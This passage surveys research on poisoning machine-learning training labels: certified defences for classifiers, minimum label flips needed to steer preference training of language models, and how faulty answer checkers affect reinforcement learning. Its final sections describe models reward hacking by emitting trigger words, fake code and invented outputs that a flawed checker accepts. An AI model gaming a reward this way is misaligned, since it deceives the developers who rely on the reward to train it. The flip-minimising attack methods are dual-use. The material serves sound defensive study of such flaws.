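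Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, protect individual predictions by adding noise to the labels on purpose. Imagine training a classifier many times, flipping each label with probability q before each run, and taking a majority vote on one test input. If an attacker changes a few labels first, the random flips produce nearly the same mixture of training sets, so a large majority must survive. With two classes, if a share p of the runs agree, the prediction is safe against r flips as long as

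r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q))

For q = 0.3, a 99% majority certifies four flips and a 99.9999% majority certifies 18. More noise increases the number of flips a given majority certifies, but it also shrinks the majority.

By this formula, certifying 175 flips with q = 0.12 requires the minority's share to be below 10⁻²³⁰. Nobody could verify a share that small by training models, so Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a bound. They use least squares to fit a linear classifier to fixed features, which are numbers that a separate network extracts from each image. The classifier's score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels with fixed weights, and a standard inequality bounds how often random flips can change its sign. The features must come from other data or from unlabelled images, because the attacker could otherwise influence them through the labels.

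On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels, for half of the test images. On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions with at most 23 flips, chosen separately for each test image. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips for 81.3% of the test images.

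### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify many more flips with a simpler idea. They sort the training images by pixel values, deal them into k parts, train one classifier on the labels in each part, and let the classifiers vote. A flipped label affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote, which can reduce the winner's lead by two. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote "cat" and the runner-up gets 200, the lead is 500 and no 249 flips can change the result. (Whether 250 flips can do so depends on the rule for ties.)

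The number of certified flips can't exceed k/2, so large certificates require many parts with few labels in each. Levine and Feizi keep the classifiers accurate by first learning features from all the images without using their labels. The table shows their results. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and the last column gives the number of flips at which half of the test images still had correct, certified predictions.

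| Data set | Parts | Average labels per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

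Using 1,000 parts instead of 50 lowers the vote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points, even though each classifier is trained on only about five labels per class. Training the 1,000 classifiers took about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to learn the features. The 392 certified flips are still only 0.8% of the labels.

These figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of flips for every test image, but a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. The model's accuracy under any single attack may therefore be well above its certified accuracy.

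*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates for voting by using each example to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the paper's conjecture holds and the classifiers learn from as few examples as any method could.

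Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data works badly when labels are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tested it on Cora-ML, a network of linked items in seven classes. A single model reached about 79% accuracy, but a vote among 80 models reached only about 40%. With 281 parts, each model would have had an average of four labels, fewer than the number of classes. Gosch and colleagues therefore let each part's model guess labels for unlabelled items and train on its most confident guesses. The guarantee still holds because a flipped label still affects only one model.

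### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Levine and Feizi's rule assumes that a single label flip can always change a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many flips it would take to change each vote.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the known result that an infinitely wide network trained on a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine that compares inputs through the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar the gradients of the network's output are for two inputs. LabelCert, an earlier exact method, searched for the worst label flips by solving a mixed-integer program, which has both whole-number and continuous unknowns. It could handle only a few hundred training examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this program by using the strong penalty on large weights described earlier. The penalty stops flips from interacting,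 so a greedy count is exact for one model, even with ten classes.

For an ensemble, the new method uses an integer program to find the fewest label flips that would change the prediction. Suppose "cat" beats "dog" by seven votes to four. An attacker must change two votes, so Levine and Feizi's rule certifies one flip. If each "cat" vote takes at least 20 flips to change, the attacker needs 40, and the new method certifies 39. With more classes, the attacker has more options, but the program reduces to a standard packing problem solvable in time proportional to the square of the number of models.

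Their results give reason to doubt the value of splitting the training data into many small parts. On CIFAR-10, a single wide model retained some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the total, while Levine and Feizi's voting ensemble had none beyond 500. When the task was to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, a single model trained with a squared loss still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the number of flips where the best ensemble had none.

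The next table gives the median number of certified flips among correctly classified images, for strongly regularised models trained on a squared loss.

| Data set | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 (10 parts) | 173 (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST | 356 (12 parts) | 82 (1,200 parts) |

The pattern reversed on CIFAR-10 with weak regularisation, and the median grew almost in proportion to the number of parts the data was split into. Splitting the data helps when a few flipped labels can change each model, but it doesn't make use of the resistance of models that are already hard to change.

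The medians in this table are all below Levine and Feizi's 392 for CIFAR-10 and 645 for MNIST, even though they exclude misclassified images, which should raise them. The new method improves the certificate for a given set of models but has not beaten the best earlier ensembles on this measure.

The CIFAR-10 model is also a neural network only in a loose sense. It has one hidden layer with no non-linear function and takes fixed features as input, so it acts as a linear classifier on those features. The certificate is exact only in the limit of infinite width. For a network of finite width w, the equivalence has an error of order ln(w)/√w, which is about 0.2 for a width of 1,000, ignoring constants.

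The calculations are also slow. On CIFAR-10, certifying one prediction took from 5 seconds with 50 parts to nearly 2 minutes with 500. At those rates, certifying all 10,000 test images would take between 14 hours and two weeks.

### Choosing between a theorem and a certificate

A theorem about SGD takes no computation to apply, but its assumptions are hard to check. Nobody can measure a margin over all photographs, or know OPT for a data set whose false labels haven't been identified. A certificate needs no such assumption and holds for the actual training set, but it covers only attacks within a fixed budget. On the ten-class tasks, the certified budgets are at most about 2% of the labels, while many of the attacks in earlier experiments changed 5% or more.

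In an apparent exception, a special version of Levine and Feizi's method reached 95.5% accuracy on the digits 1 and 7 and certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. Certifying against that many flips is plausible only if the unlabelled images already fall into two clear groups, so that the labels are needed only to show which group is which digit.

A guarantee that holds on average can hide harm to one person. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example of deciding who receives a loan or parole, where a guarantee for each individual matters more than one for the population. But an individual guarantee only ensures that flipped labels didn't change the decision, which could still be wrong.

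Neither approach covers a large modern network trained from scratch on all its data. The theorems concern networks with one hidden layer and a fixed output layer. The certificates that cover the most flips rely on features learned without labels, so they assume that the attacker has not changed the images. Levine and Feizi trained whole networks from raw images in a version of their method that lets the attacker change the data in any way. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, accuracy fell to 70.2%, and half of the test images were certified against nine inserted or deleted examples. A flip counts as one deletion and one insertion, so this covers four flips. The voting rule certifies no flips for a single network trained on the whole data set.

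## Flipped preferences and rewards in language model training

Certificates for classifiers cover changes to a fixed set of labels. A language model learns mostly by predicting text, which has no such labels, but developers then shape its answers with two kinds of judgement. In preference training, an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker marks each answer right or wrong, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. An attacker can flip either kind of judgement, as can a careless annotator or a faulty program.

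### What a flipped preference does to the gradient

A common approach first trains a reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. In the simplest version, the score is w·φ, where w is the reward model's weights and φ is a list of features computed from the prompt and the answer. If d is the first answer's features minus the second's, the reward model's probability that the first answer is preferred is σ(w·d). This is logistic regression with d as the input, so a flip again shifts the gradient by exactly d or −d, whatever the weights.

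Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. For each of the two answers in a pair, it measures how much training has raised the log-probability relative to a reference copy of the model. It then takes the difference between the two results, multiplies it by a constant β and applies the logistic loss. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied DPO for log-linear models, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for each prompt. They proved that flipping a preference label shifts the gradient by plus or minus β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the weights. In a full neural network, the shift depends on the current weights.

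### How many flips a target requires

Suppose an attacker wants DPO to end at chosen weights, and let g be the gradient of the clean loss there, summed over all comparisons. The attacker must cancel g, as in the attacks that add data, but can use only the shifts that existing comparisons provide. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1. The features of two answers then differ by at most 2, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least

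‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. If the attacker can accept a leftover gradient of length ε, the minimum is (‖g‖ − ε)/(2β).

For example, suppose there are 100 comparisons with a single feature, which is 0.5 higher in the better answer, with β = 1 and a penalty of θ²/2 on the weight θ. An attacker who wants θ = −1, which favours the worse answers, has to cancel a gradient of −32.1. The bound gives a minimum of 17 flips, but the attacker needs about 64 because each flip shifts the gradient by only 0.5. With many features, the available shifts may also point in the wrong directions, and deciding whether any set of flips will work is NP-hard. A smaller β weakens each flip, but it doesn't necessarily protect the model, because β also multiplies the clean gradients that make up most of g.

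A sharper limit accounts for the directions of the shifts. If 100 flips each shift the gradient by the same amount in the same direction, together they move it 100 times as far as one flip. Shifts of the same size move it only ten times as far if their directions are all perpendicular to each other, and at most 33 times as far if the cosine between any two is no more than 0.1 in absolute value. Preference data is therefore harder to poison when its comparisons are varied. Yang and colleagues use this limit to certify that no attack with a given number of flips can reach a target.

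Their experiments on real preferences were small, with seven flips among 50 comparisons and ten among 401. They chose the flips at random and used the resulting model as the target, so a solution always existed. In the smaller test, their algorithms recovered all seven flips. The attacked model's answer probabilities differed from the clean model's by a total of 0.224, and from the target's by about 0.012. These results confirm the algebra but don't show how many flips would make a large language model harmful.

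### Fewer flips with the same effect

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from a set of flips that already produces the attacker's reward model and ask how few would have been enough. If the features stay fixed, training stops where

Σ σ(w·dᵢ)dᵢ = Σ θᵢdᵢ

Here θᵢ is the share of annotators who prefer the first answer in comparison i. The labels appear only in the sum on the right, so any two sets of labels with the same sum train the same reward model. Finding the set that differs least from the original labels is a convex problem if θᵢ may take any value between 0 and 1.

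The bounds on the minimum cost depend on v, the projection of the original label changes onto the part that affects this sum. The minimum cost is at least the sum of the squares of v's entries divided by their largest absolute value. It is at most the sum of the entries' absolute values, if applying v keeps every θᵢ between 0 and 1.

Suppose four comparisons have feature differences of 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the attacker flips the first three. Then v has entries of size 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so the smallest equivalent attack needs between 1 and 1.5 flips. Flipping only the fourth comparison gives the same sum, so the minimum is 1 flip.

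When there are more comparisons than features, many sets of labels share the same sum, which gives the attacker more room to reduce the number of flips. Adding features can raise the minimum number of flips but never lower it. If training also changes the features, several reward models may fit the labels equally well, and the attacker's success depends on which one training produces.

Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on three language models, starting from an attack that flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer. The method cut the number of flips by 20% to 30% on a set of 160,800 comparisons and by 8% to 13% on a set of 73,907. It cut none on a set of 3,820, where the models had more features than there were training comparisons. With the largest cut, from 5% of labels to about 3.5%, the effect also halved, with answers 27% longer than the clean model's instead of 55%. The researchers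 had trained all the weights and rounded the labels to whole flips, so the guarantee of an equal effect no longer applied.

### What a wrong verdict does to the gradient

Most RLVR studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

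Suppose two of the eight answers in a group are right. With correct verdicts, the right answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the checker also accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted answers have an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. If it instead rejects one of the right answers, that answer and the six wrong ones have an advantage of −0.38, and the remaining right answer has +2.65. One flipped verdict therefore changes the advantage of every answer in the group. If all eight verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the weights.

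### The sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where such errors lead. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly, FP the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FP − FN

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation s, so a right answer's advantage is on average J/s higher than a wrong one's.

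To follow p through training, write p = σ(z) for an adjustable number z. As z rises, log p grows at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) falls at the rate p. Wrong answers occur with probability p and right ones with probability 1 − p, so the average change in z is proportional to

p(1 − p) · (average advantage of wrong answers − average advantage of right answers) = −p(1 − p) · J/s

Since p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as z, the result for a step size γ is

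dp/dt = −γ · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)²

Apart from the leading minus sign, every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p falls or rises. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, p changes only by chance. The model must sometimes answer correctly at the start, because at p = 1 there are no correct answers to reinforce.

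If the checker flips each verdict with probability η, then J = 1 − 2η, so the threshold is η = 0.5. A model that is right half the time improves at 40% of the clean speed when η = 0.3 and gets worse at 20% of that speed when η = 0.6.

When a checker's two error rates differ, the share of wrong verdicts is a poor guide to whether the model will improve. Suppose a checker accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, while the model answers wrongly 90% of the time. Then 55% of all verdicts are wrong, but the model still improves because the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (90% versus 60%, so J is 0.3).

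### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped the test results at fixed rates and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt. It solved about 12.8% before training.

| J | Wrong answers accepted (FP) | Right answers rejected (FN) | Solved at first attempt |
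|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero matches the theory well. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that worse models write longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero, and that this lowers J further.

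False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this to the final stage of learning, but the checker that never rejects a right answer does better under their formulas at that stage. The early stage explains the result better. When most answers are wrong, a checker that accepts no wrong answers accepts very few answers, so s is small and each right answer it accepts has a large advantage. At p = 0.87, J/s is 1.6 for that checker and 0.7 for the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers. The difference is smaller but in the same direction for groups of eight answers, as in this experiment.

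### Whether noise changes only the speed

In the equation, p eventually reaches zero for any J above zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes how fast the model learns but not the final result, and estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The delay grows as the model improves, because noise also keeps s large. At η = 0.3, with 1% of answers still wrong, the equation predicts learning at 9% of its noise-free speed.

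Every noisy run finished with lower accuracy than the clean one. Either slower learning or a lower ceiling on accuracy could explain this, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Rad and colleagues leave open what accuracy the noisy runs would eventually reach.

In Rad and colleagues' equations, a smaller J can lower the model's final accuracy if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as it often does. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J weakens only the reward. For example, suppose the model starts with 50% wrong answers and the reward term has ten times the weight of the penalty. Wrong answers settle at about 7% with correct verdicts and at about 21% with η = 0.3, however long training runs. Rad and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their experiment.

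Other experiments with random flips give mixed results. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, reversing all the verdicts in a group with probability η. This reverses every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is 1 − 2η times the clean one. The model's score on 90 other problems stayed within one point of clean training up to η = 20% and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially from 40%. Because there were so few problems and runs, the uncertainty at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Flipping the verdicts on single answers did more harm. At η = 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training.

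Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and found that the model and the training settings strongly affect how much damage the errors do. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of rewards flipped, against 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. According to Gupta and Joshi, scores fell by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which flips the verdict on each answer independently. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they omitted GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring that limit recovered about six points in a short test.

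The claim about speed holds for an idealised model with random errors, no penalty and unlimited training. Developers stop training after a fixed budget, so a delay leaves them with a less accurate model.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

An error in the answer key affects every attempt at that question in the same way. If the key contains a wrong answer that the model never gives, the checker rejects every attempt, so FP = 0, FN = 1 and J = 0 for that question. If the model sometimes gives that wrong answer, FP is above zero and J is negative. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the first case inactive noise and the second active noise.

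A model can still learn the right answer to such a question if training on correctly marked questions carries over to it. Yang and colleagues express this condition as a critical share of wrong keys. If correct and wrong keys have equally strong effects, and a correct key's effect is half as strong on other questions, the critical share is one third. With full carry-over, it is one half. In their tests, accuracy on questions with correct and wrong keys rose together at first and diverged later. Even inactive noise lowered performance when they trained Qwen3-4B on 800 problems. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5 with 10% of the keys wrong, 38.7 with 30% and 36.1 with 50%.

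Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models tolerated more corruption. They replaced correct answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the keys corrupted, most combinations of model and subject performed close to how they did with clean keys. Qwen models continued to improve on mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, deteriorated at 50% and above. Llama's training rewards on mathematics rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, which suggests that it was memorising the keys. Further training on mathematical text and worked solutions before RLVR let a Llama model improve even with 70% of the keys corrupted.

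Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, disputed earlier reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. They rechecked the data set and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. After they removed these, 12,769 wrong keys remained, and the model trained on them finished 8 to 10 points below one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The gap grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong.

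More training probably wouldn't recover these losses, since Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement after three passes through the data. The losses also contradict Rahman and colleagues less sharply than the title suggests. A loss of 1.5 points still leaves performance close to that of clean training, and a model can gain from corrupted keys, though less than it would from correct ones.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real mistakes in a data set for translating questions into database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples. Across five models, accuracy was 5% to 12% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

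Gupta and Joshi resolve much of the dispute by separating random flips from wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes. They also show that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence is narrow. In one of these studies, random rewards, for which J was zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A model that has already memorised the answers can look robust to noise because it has little to learn from the rewards.

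### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Checkers also make systematic errors, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain word. Suppose a model works through sums step by step and is right half the time, but 1% of its answers consist of an invented number and a keyword that the checker always accepts. The checker accepts only about 2% of wrong answers, so J is 0.98 and the theory predicts fast learning. But a step-by-step answer earns 0.5 on average and a keyword answer always earns 1, so training favours the keyword. Unless step-by-step answers become almost perfect first, the keyword spreads to every answer. Accuracy then falls to zero, and so does J, because the unchanged checker now accepts every wrong answer.

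The equation for p doesn't capture this because it gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance, as random flips do. At η = 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for any wrong answer, so training doesn't favour any kind of wrong answer.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic checker errors by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random flips mainly delayed learning. A checker that rejected right answers in a particular format also mainly delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format. When the checker accepted every answer containing a chosen word, the effect depended heavily on the word. Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

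Each trigger word came with different behaviour. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly, but once the checker accepts everything, the reward no longer favours correct answers. With "python", the model wrote imitation code and made up the output, so training reinforced a habit that replaced the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi add that an error is dangerous only if the model produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it and the trigger earns more reward than doing the task properly. When the checker accepted a trigger only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

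A low error rate before training therefore gives little protection. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted answers close to the right number, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps, and accuracy stopped improving. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number made accuracy collapse, even though it made fewer errors than the two-sided checker. This may be because a one-sided tolerance makes it safer for the model to aim slightly to that side of the right number.

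Language models used as judges can have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept. When Plesner and colleagues used a judge with 4 billion parameters to predict whether code would pass its tests, the trained model's score on real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. These were single runs, and they don't show which of the smaller judge's errors lowered the score.

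Corrections designed for random noise, which adjust the gradient using known error rates, may not help. Zhu and Kang found that one such correction failed on wrong answer keys even with the true error rates. Occasional use of a reliable checker works better. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct checker at every tenth step meant that learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing collapse required a correct checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.
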